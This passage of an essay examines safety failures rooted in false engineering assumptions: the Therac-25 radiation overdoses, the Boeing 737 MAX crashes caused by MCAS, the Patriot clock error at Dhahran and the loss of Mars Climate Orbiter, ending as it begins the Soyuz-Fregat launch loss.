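While the machine waits for the operator, a setup routine runs several hundred times. A variable called Class3 shows whether the software still has to check the turntable's position. If Class3 is not zero, another task must check the position and block the beam if it is wrong. The programmer made Class3 nonzero by having the setup routine add 1 to it on every pass.

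Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0, so Class3 returned to 0 on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of those passes. The machine fired its full 25-million-volt beam with no target in the way and no magnets spreading it, and the mirror scattered the beam onto the patient's chest. The machine paused after five or six seconds, and the operator pressed P. AECL repaired the software by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

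When Class3 became too large for its storage, it returned to zero without signalling an error. A number also became too large for its storage on Ariane 5, but there the processor signalled an error and the unit shut down. An FDA official thought the Class3 fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident, which AECL had blamed on a switch.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, checked whether the Therac-20 that the university used to train students had the same fault. He had noticed that its fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week, and then gave no trouble for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits triggered the Tyler bug and blew the fuses.

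The Therac-20 therefore contained one of the errors that later killed people, but the error had hurt nobody there. The Therac-20's record was good evidence that the whole machine was safe, but not that its software was, because the circuits protected patients whether or not the program was right. The fuses blew when the software made this error, but nobody used that as evidence about the software because everyone took the blown fuses for a nuisance.

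*Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) says the designers considered the Therac-20's software free of faults because the machine had never failed, and that they never heard about the times its interlocks had stepped in. There is little evidence of what the designers thought, but AECL's first safety analysis, written in March 1983, supports this reading. It assumed that extensive testing, including "under field conditions on teletherapy units", had reduced programming errors. The Therac-25 had gone on sale only a few months earlier, so these units were probably older machines. The Therac-25's own record was also short. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) puts it at roughly 50,000 hours before the first accident, a sixth of what the lowest grade of safety claim requires.

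### A risk analysis without the software

The 1983 analysis was a *fault tree*, in which engineers start from a dangerous event, work back to the failures that could cause it, and combine the probabilities of those failures. AECL's tree included the computer, but apparently only as hardware that might break or suffer random disturbances. It left out any remaining programming errors, although safety now depended mostly on the software. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

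After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. It could not reproduce the failure but found that a fault in one switch could make the position ambiguous. It changed the design so the computer could still identify the position if one switch failed, and added a software check on the turntable's movement. AECL then announced that these changes improved safety "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

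Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, guesses how AECL arrived at the figure. Such a switch typically fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, and if an accident now requires a switch failure and some other failure as well, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. This is only valid if the failures are independent and the analysis includes every route to an accident. If software errors can also put the turntable in the wrong place, the total risk is roughly

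P = P(switch) + P(software)

and the new design reduces only the first term. If software had caused half the risk, the change would have made the machine at most twice as safe, however good the new switches were.

The figure misled staff at the Yakima clinic, which had its modified machine by September 1985. When a patient developed a striped burn that December, they considered the slots in a beam-shaping tray, her chemotherapy and the wires in her heating pad as possible causes. The clinic's physicist later wrote that with such an improvement in safety, the staff did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned. AECL wrote to the clinic that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although the company already knew about the Hamilton accident.

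A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended in September 1985 that AECL fit a device to measure the turntable's position separately from the computer, and the Canadian regulator asked for an independent interlock that November. AECL did neither at the time. After the second Yakima accident, it added the device, a turntable interlock, and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessively strong pulse.

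### Safety belongs to the system

Leveson and Turner concluded that "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. They warned against the common assumption among engineers that heavily used software is safer to reuse, because the old system may have contained something that made the software's errors harmless. They thought that rewriting the software from scratch might often be safer. They also advised engineers to keep the standard interlocks when adding computer control, and never to design a machine in which a single software error can cause a catastrophe.

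FDA officials reached a similar view. In February 1987 one wrote that even if AECL's latest software correction worked, he was not convinced that the program was free of other errors that could cause serious injury. AECL's final plan, in July, added several hardware protections and corrected the known bugs. Ed Miller, who directed standards enforcement at the FDA's device centre, would not claim that anyone had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new protections would prevent disasters.

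Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that little had improved after thirty years. Engineers still replaced hardware protection with software, and some industry practices and government standards still treated reused software as safer. She also put the original claim more strongly, arguing that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and that the flaws that killed people on the Therac-25 were not dangerous on the Therac-20.

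This is right about injuries, but code quality still matters. Even an interlock that nearly always works will sometimes fail, and those failures matter less often when the software sends fewer dangerous commands. Leveson and Turner called good software engineering a minimum requirement.

Leveson also writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She bases this on thirty years of investigating accidents and reading reports on them, and gives no count. Ariane 5 fits this pattern, but the Therac-25, her best-known case, does not. She and Turner had acknowledged the exception in 1993, when they called the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique" because they involved coding errors.

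### Was it simply bad code?

If the programmer had cleared one flag later and set one variable to a fixed value, the Tyler accidents and the second one at Yakima would probably not have happened. On this view, the accidents are a lesson in programming, and the missing interlocks are secondary. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) identifies the root cause as a *race condition*, an error that appears only when events happen in a certain order or at a certain speed. It adds that nobody had formally verified the code, that is, proved mathematically that it had the required properties. It also mentions that AECL had removed hardware protection on the assumption that software alone would be enough.

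Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, tried something close to such a proof. They built small models of the Therac-25 and the Therac-20 in which the terminal, beam and turntable each move between a few states. The model's environment, E, is a nurse who chooses a mode, presses enter, waits for "beam ready" and fires the beam. The safety property, P, is that the machine never fires an X-ray beam unless the flattener is in place. If C is the machine, the question is whether

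E ‖ C ⊨ P

which means that the nurse and the machine, running together, always satisfy P. They do, for both machines. Engineers who had verified the Therac-25 against this nurse would have passed it.

Meira-Góes and colleagues then added actions to E that the nurse was not supposed to take, and calculated how many of them each machine could tolerate. The Therac-25 tolerated repeated presses of enter, but overall it was strictly less robust than the Therac-20. The comparison exposed the software bug, and after they corrected it, the two machines were equally robust. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) reached the same result for the Therac-25 with another method, and found that the machine was vulnerable when a nurse chose one mode and then selected another.

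This result supports both sides. The code was at fault, since correcting it was enough to make the model safe. But a proof would have found the fault only if E included an operator who changes the mode after entering it, and including one takes knowledge of how people work, which cannot come from the code. Such changes were normal in practice. AECL had provided a key for them, and the Tyler operator often needed it because most of her patients received X-rays. The models are very simple and represent the Tyler fault, not the Yakima one.

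The history of the repairs is a better argument for interlocks. After the Tyler accidents, AECL knew about the race condition and told clinics to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. Nine months later, an unrelated bug caused the second Yakima accident. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler but not yet installed would have prevented it. These included the circuit that cut the beam after one excessive pulse. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is credible because the circuit reacted to the strength of the beam, whatever bug had caused it. AECL's engineers only had to know which pulses were too strong to design the circuit, whereas making the Therac-25 safe by correcting its code would have required finding every such error.

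The Therac-25 accidents can therefore be called a boundary failure, though not purely one. AECL's programmer made mistakes that the move to a new machine does not excuse, and its designers removed the equipment that had made one of those mistakes harmless. An interlock also protects only against the dangers its designers had in mind. Users complained that the Therac-25 sometimes delivered 10 to 30 per cent less radiation than prescribed, and a circuit that detects excessive pulses would not have caught that.

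## 737 MAX: an assumed pilot response

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading, and a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS worked as Boeing had specified. Boeing had accepted the risk of a wrong MCAS command because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it at once. Unlike AECL, Boeing had written down its assumption, which came largely from its regulator's guidance.

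The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigation agency, took part in both foreign investigations. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) analyses Boeing's reasoning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked experts from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff to examine the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), covers Boeing's analysis of MCAS in more detail.

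### Why Boeing added MCAS

An aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which its wings meet the air, the *angle of attack*, is too steep. The 737 measures this angle with a small vane on each side of the fuselage. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which tilts the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tailplane. The tailplane, or *stabiliser*, can also swivel. Pilots *trim* the aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. They move it with electric switches on the control wheel or by turning a trim wheel by hand.

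The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines had larger fans and new casings, and Boeing's tests showed that these pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack and medium speed. The design therefore risked failing the rules on how an airliner must handle in manoeuvres. Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which swivelled the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

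MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. Once the angle fell, it returned the stabiliser to its earlier position. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches. If they did and the measured angle was still too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again after five seconds.

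The repeat makes sense if the aircraft is close to a stall, since the danger remains. If a vane is stuck at a false high value, the cycle never ends, and each correction by the pilots delays the next activation by only five seconds. MCAS relied on one vane at a time, although the aircraft had two. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS had no *voting*, in which software compares several sensors and rejects one that disagrees. Its authority was also not limited enough to keep the effects of a failure as mild as Boeing's safety rating implied.

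### The extension to low speeds

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new or novel, partly because a military tanker version of the Boeing 767 already had a function of that name. The review team disagreed, because the two versions differed in important ways in function and implementation. It concluded that Boeing had reused data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they suited the MAX.

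The first version of MCAS for the MAX, like the tanker's, worked only at high speed, where it helped during tightening turns. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also had unacceptable stall characteristics at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speed, and engineers added low-speed values to the table the software took its commands from.

A control surface has less effect in slower air, so the stabiliser had to move further at low speed. The limit is usually given as 0.6 degrees for the high-speed version of MCAS and 2.5 degrees at low speed. The accident flights are consistent with the larger figure. Their first automatic inputs lasted ten and nine seconds, which at MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second is about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

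The larger limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A version limited to 0.6 degrees would have stopped by itself after little more than two seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds would have faced the same 0.6 degrees as one who took four. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, the slower pilot faced more than twice as much movement as the faster one. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

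Boeing's engineers analysed single and multiple failures of MCAS using revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so adding the low-speed values needed no new analysis. The NTSB reports that pilots did re-evaluate the hazard in a motion simulator after the change and that Boeing kept the rating as it was, but this test had a serious gap.

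### How the hazard rating depended on the pilots

In aircraft certification, a *functional hazard assessment* rates how severe the loss or malfunction of each function would be. The rating (minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic) determines how improbable a failure has to be and how much protection the designers must provide. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement, up to the function's full limit, as "major" in normal flight. By Boeing's definition, a major event should be remote and might reduce the crew's control or the system's redundancy, or increase the crew's workload.

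Boeing told the NTSB that it made four assumptions about pilots in such assessments, for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an input they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve increased forces on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
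- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for dealing with the failure.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and the agency's flight test guide. Boeing reasoned from them that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column getting heavier, and could return to level flight with the column alone or by trimming. If the nose-down inputs continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a *runaway stabiliser* and follow the procedure for it: hold the column firmly, turn off the autopilot, set two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and trim by hand.

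In Michael Jackson's scheme, R was the claim that an unwanted MCAS movement would only make the flight harder for a while, and the four assumptions about pilots were part of K. R does not follow without those assumptions, because an aircraft that has just taken off and keeps trimming itself nose-down will hit the ground unless somebody stops it.

Boeing also made an assumption about repeated activations. It concluded that several were no worse than one, since the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by *d* degrees and the crew's correction after activation *i* moves it back by *cᵢ*. After *n* activations the aircraft is out of trim by

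(*d* − *c*₁) + (*d* − *c*₂) + … + (*d* − *cₙ*).

If the crew fully corrects the trim after each activation, no error accumulates, but if they fall short by a tenth of a degree each time, the aircraft is two degrees out of trim after twenty activations, fewer than the Lion Air crew faced.

The "major" rating meant that Boeing only had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Boeing rated another MCAS failure "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. It multiplied the probability of that failure by 10⁻³ to allow for how often the aircraft would be in certain parts of its flight envelope, so the failure itself had to be no more likely than 10⁻⁴. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice and that the FAA had intended the factor for choosing flight tests.

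Boeing also simplified its analysis of the angle-of-attack vanes. Its single and multiple failure analysis examined only the worst combination, with one vane lost and the other wrong. That combination was already catastrophic before MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added the function. A false reading from one vane seems less severe but is far more likely, and it was enough to start the chain of events in both accidents.

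### Where four seconds came from

The four-second figure came from guidance for test flights. The FAA told test pilots to delay their response to a deliberate malfunction, often by one second for recognising it and three for reacting. Manufacturers appear to have assumed that airline pilots respond in the same time.

The review team found no studies to support the assumed response times. The three-second figure went back decades, and FAA guidance from 1968 was written for crews who constantly monitored their autopilot. Autopilots have since become so reliable that pilots may no longer watch them as closely. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than a second, so nobody had to show that one second was long enough. FAA studies of private and other non-airline pilots had found that some took many seconds, and occasionally many minutes, to recognise and respond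 to a malfunction. In a NASA study, current airline pilots were also substantially slower than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the events.

A test pilot knows which failure is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no failure. The FAA's rule for conducting test flights had become an assumption about how airline pilots would respond.

Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737 generation, and it used this as an argument for keeping the two aircraft alike. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot. Pilots could not learn about MCAS from the operating manual either, because the information was removed from the draft during certification. The FAA board that assessed training needs was therefore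 not fully aware of the function.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing used an engineering flight simulator to test its assumptions about pilots. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, felt the column get heavier, and then responded. Boeing told the NTSB that the test examined the response to an unwanted MCAS movement "regardless of underlying cause".

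In an aircraft, though, the false angle-of-attack reading that causes the trim movement has other effects as well. It sets off the *stick shaker*, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also distorts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts because the two sides no longer match. None of this happened in the tests, because the engineers had simulated only the trim movement, not the failed vane.

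What the tests could help to estimate was

P(crew responds in time | the stabiliser moves),

whereas the safety of the MAX depended on

P(crew responds in time | a vane fails and the stabiliser moves).

The second probability is likely to be lower, because a shaking column and contradictory instruments distract the crew. The Ariane engineers made a similar substitution when they replaced the inertial units with software modules in their simulations.

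Boeing also carried over assumptions from earlier 737s about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally validating them. The review team found that MCAS had made these assumptions invalid under certain conditions, because a false reading could now also cause MCAS to push the nose down. Nobody had fully assessed the crew's workload with MCAS included.

Members of the review team who tried the simulator also found that its hand-operated trim wheel did not reproduce the forces of a real one. Boeing's runaway procedure ended with the pilots turning the trim wheel.

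### Three flights with a false reading

MCAS activated in response to false angle-of-attack readings on three flights. One was the flight before Lion Air 610, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The left vane read too high each time, as these flight recorder figures from the NTSB show.

| Flight | Left vane above right vane | First automatic nose-down input | How the crew dealt with the trim | Deaths |
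|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before 610 | About 20° | 10 s | Countered several inputs, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | 0 |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | 10 s | Countered more than 20 inputs, the last few only in part | 189 |
| Ethiopian 302 | About 59° | 9 s | Countered the first input in part and the second fully, then apparently used the cutout switches while still out of trim | 157 |

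On the first of these flights, the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and moved the switches to cutout, then back. The problem returned almost immediately, so the captain cut out the electric trim for the rest of the flight. According to The Independent, a third pilot travelling on the flight deck helped solve the problem. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, a news report on the Indonesian investigation, the crew did not report the runaway trim, so the next crew did not know about it.

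The crew of flight 610 first had to make sense of their instruments. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and then its speed. The nose-down inputs stopped while the crew had the flaps extended for almost two minutes, because MCAS works only with the flaps up. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS commanded more than twenty nose-down movements in the next six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft flying, but the first officer lost control after the captain handed it over to him.

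The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the crash, requiring pilots who had a false angle-of-attack reading to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure, set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Four months later the Ethiopian crew discussed those switches shortly after the second automatic input, and the recorder data are consistent with the crew having moved them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The trim wheel becomes harder to turn by hand as an aircraft flies faster and gets further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up movements of the electric trim, which suggests that somebody had switched it back on. MCAS acted five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched down.

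The Ethiopian flight is harder to explain under Boeing's assumptions, because the crew apparently did reach the memorised procedure but used the cutout switches before restoring the trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the procedure put more emphasis on using the electric trim first, and that the FAA account for crews using the switches too early.

### The crews, the mechanics and the design

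KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, published their final report on the Lion Air crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), a year after it happened. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), a summary for Cranfield University, lists nine contributing factors and describes Boeing as the catalyst. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators also cited a lack of proper pilot training.

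The faulty vane was second-hand, and Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had miscalibrated it by 21 degrees. Investigators could not establish whether mechanics had tested it properly when they installed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the FAA revoked the shop's certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out. A correct calibration, a test on installation or a full entry in the maintenance log might each have prevented the accident.

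Investigators argued more bitterly about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed it to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false reading, according to the extract in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. ENA (2022) reported that the transport minister said the report confirmed that nothing had been wrong before take-off. The report left out comments from the NTSB, and the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

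According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022), the NTSB's main complaint was that the Ethiopian investigators had not sufficiently considered the crew's performance. The NTSB also disputed two findings of fact. It had given the Ethiopian investigators evidence that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. It also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. The French BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* likewise lists inappropriate crew actions, placing them between the damage to the sensor and the activation of MCAS.

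Both sides had a stake in the findings, since Ethiopia was investigating its national airline and the United States had designed and certified the aircraft. The NTSB's point about documentation seems right for the Ethiopian crew, but it does not apply to the Lion Air pilots, who flew before Boeing sent the information out. Whether a bird or an internal fault caused the vane to fail makes little difference to the case against the design. If anything, a bird strike would strengthen that case, because better maintenance cannot prevent one.

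The crews' mistakes contributed to both crashes. The hazard rating would still be defensible if those two crews had been unusually poor and most others would have responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are too few to settle this, but the available evidence, including the studies of reaction times, is against it. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from one another and did not match the assumptions, even on the flight that landed safely. The rating also covered every crew an airline might roster, so Boeing needed an assumption that held for weak and distracted crews too, or a design that could tolerate their responses.

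Comparing the readings of the two vanes could have prevented both accidents, since they differed by 20 degrees in the first and 59 degrees in the second. Boeing's own instructions for safe design put removing a hazard, or protecting against it in the design, ahead of relying on pilots to deal with it. The review team found that Boeing had not followed these instructions with MCAS.

### An assumption on paper that nobody revisited

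Boeing recorded its assumptions in internal documents called coordination sheets, separately from its requirements management system. An engineer working on the requirements for the low-speed version would therefore not have seen the assumptions about pilots alongside those requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no obvious feedback loop for checking that an assumption still held as the design developed.

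The FAA was poorly placed to notice the flawed assumption about pilot response. It had delegated much of the certification to a unit of about 1,500 people at Boeing, overseen by an FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself but later delegated that too. It received a summary of the functional hazard assessment, without the underlying assumptions, too late to influence the design. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, and the certification plans did not mention its extension to low speeds.

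The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It thought that FAA specialists who understood MCAS would have asked for a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. This is plausible, but it is less clear that the FAA would have questioned the assumptions about pilots, because Boeing could cite the FAA's own guidance for them.

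The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) divides the blame for the crashes more widely, among "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", a lack of transparency among the company's managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, but the panel of aviation authorities had already reached similar conclusions about the assumptions and the oversight.

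### What changed afterwards

The MAX was grounded worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. The FAA's (2021) review of the redesigned aircraft listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor first among the safety issues and the repeated MCAS commands second. The new software compares the two sensors and activates MCAS only once for each high reading. Both changes reduce the harm from a slow response without anyone needing to know how slowly pilots respond.

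The process that had produced the rating was still in use for other aircraft, which is why the NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Listed in the NTSB's (2019) letter to the agency, they cover four matters:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots, this time with every alert that might accompany the failure. Manufacturers of other airliners certified in the United States should do the same, and the FAA should notify foreign regulators.
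- The FAA should develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
- It should then write those methods into its regulations and guidance.
- It should develop standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts sound together, and then require such systems.

*Testing must gauge pilot responses to flight deck alerts* (Aerospace America, 2019) quotes an FAA spokesman who welcomed the seven recommendations and promised to review them. NTSB chairman Sumwalt told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019) that the Indonesian investigators repeated all seven in their final report and added 25 of their own.

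Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 105(a), which the FAA explains in *N 8110.120*, requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the agency safety-critical information, even where the FAA has delegated certification work. This includes the intended functions and failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. That describes MCAS almost exactly, so under such a rule the FAA should have received a full account of it. The requirement only gets the information to the FAA, though, and someone there still has to ask whether pilots will respond as the manufacturer expects.

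Industry has done some of the work on that question. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, had a working group examine the human-factors recommendations that followed the crashes. GAMA (2023) identified twelve topics, including assumptions about flight crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots. In December 2024 the group published a method for predicting crew errors and judging their severity (GAMA, *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*). *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (GAMA, 2025), published a year later, is a guide to choosing test participants who resemble the pilots who will fly the aircraft.

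These are close to the methods that the NTSB asked the FAA to develop, but a trade association's publications are not binding unless the regulator adopts them. As of 2026, it is unclear how far the FAA has acted on the recommendations that reach beyond the MAX, or whether it has replaced the one-second and three-second figures. The FAA kept those figures when it revised its flight-test guide in 2018, and in 2019 the review team asked for numbers based on scientific studies that account for surprise and everything else happening in the cockpit.

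## Other assumptions that failed: running time, launch site, units and message format

Boeing's false assumption was about people. In five other failures between 1991 and 2024, engineers made simpler false assumptions about how long a machine would run, what units a file used, how a rocket would be oriented at launch, which place a name referred to, and how many values a program would receive. The first failure contributed to 28 deaths. The others injured nobody, but they led to the loss of a Mars probe and 19 satellites, a day of disrupted air traffic over Britain, and crashes on millions of computers.

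### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the air base there but never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the battery's clock.

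The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. It had to keep moving to avoid detection, so they assumed that a battery would run for only a few hours at one location.

Running time matters because of how the Patriot follows a target. Once the radar has detected an object, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to calculate a *range gate*, the area of sky where the object should appear next. It ignores everything outside the gate. The clock counts tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer has to convert into seconds. In binary, one tenth is a recurring fraction, as one third is in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. GAO's figures match a value with 23 binary places, which is too small by

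0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds

for each tenth of a second. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, so the error grows to

3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO lists how far this moves the gate away from a Scud:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
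| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target is outside the gate. The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, although GAO elsewhere gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still put the target far outside the gate.

The error was harmless in the use the designers had in mind. After three hours, the gate for an aircraft at 1,500 miles per hour would be off by about 7 metres. In the Gulf, the Army placed batteries in permanent positions and ran them for long periods against much faster targets. The higher speed alone would have mattered little, since even for a Scud the gate shifts only about 20 metres after three hours.

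The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Patriot loses a Scud at 50 per cent, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was

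8 × 50/20 = 20 hours.

Army officials did not do this calculation. They thought the Israeli batteries were unusual in running for eight hours or more, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to miss a target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

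### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, as it arrived at the planet on 23 September 1999. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had calculated its path partly from a file listing the push from each small thruster firing. They assumed the figures were in newton-seconds, the metric unit. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the ground software had written them in pound-force seconds.

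This assumption had never been true of that file, but the navigators had good reason to believe it, because the written interface specification required newton-seconds and the equivalent software on the spacecraft used them. The loss began with a programming error that made the ground software violate its specification. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so if a firing gave the spacecraft a push of 44.5 newton-seconds, the file recorded 10. The navigators read this as 10 newton-seconds and missed 78 per cent of the push.

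The navigators also assumed that the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panel was off to one side, so the pressure of sunlight tended to turn the spacecraft. Flywheels absorbed the turning, and the thrusters fired from time to time to slow the flywheels down. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect, but later dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

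Each firing added a little to the error over the nine-month journey. The orbiter should have passed 226 kilometres above Mars, and could have survived a pass as low as about 80. NASA later estimated that it passed as low as 57. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, the expected number of firings would have put the orbiter only 12 to 17 kilometres too low. This calculation is not NASA's, and it leaves out the timing of the firings and the navigators' corrections along the way. Still, it suggests that the mission might have survived the wrong units if the spacecraft had been as much like Surveyor as the navigators thought.

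Errors in the file's format kept the navigators from using it for the first four months. Within about a week of starting to use it, in April 1999, they saw that its figures were too low. They could not easily tell by how much, because they measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only movement towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that. They reported this by e-mail instead of through the project's formal procedure. The spacecraft was also sending its own calculations of each change in velocity. Comparing these with the tracking data might have exposed the error, but the navigators did not know about the spacecraft's calculations until long after launch.

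About an hour before arrival, new tracking data put the closest approach as low as 110 kilometres. The team had discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared for one.

### Soyuz-Fregat from Vostochny, 2017

On 28 November 2017 a Soyuz rocket carrying a weather satellite and 18 smaller ones took off from Vostochny, Russia's new launch site in the Far East. The rocket worked normally, but its Fregat upper stage, which was meant to take the satellites into their orbits, turned to the wrong orientation before firing its engine. All 19 satellites were lost.

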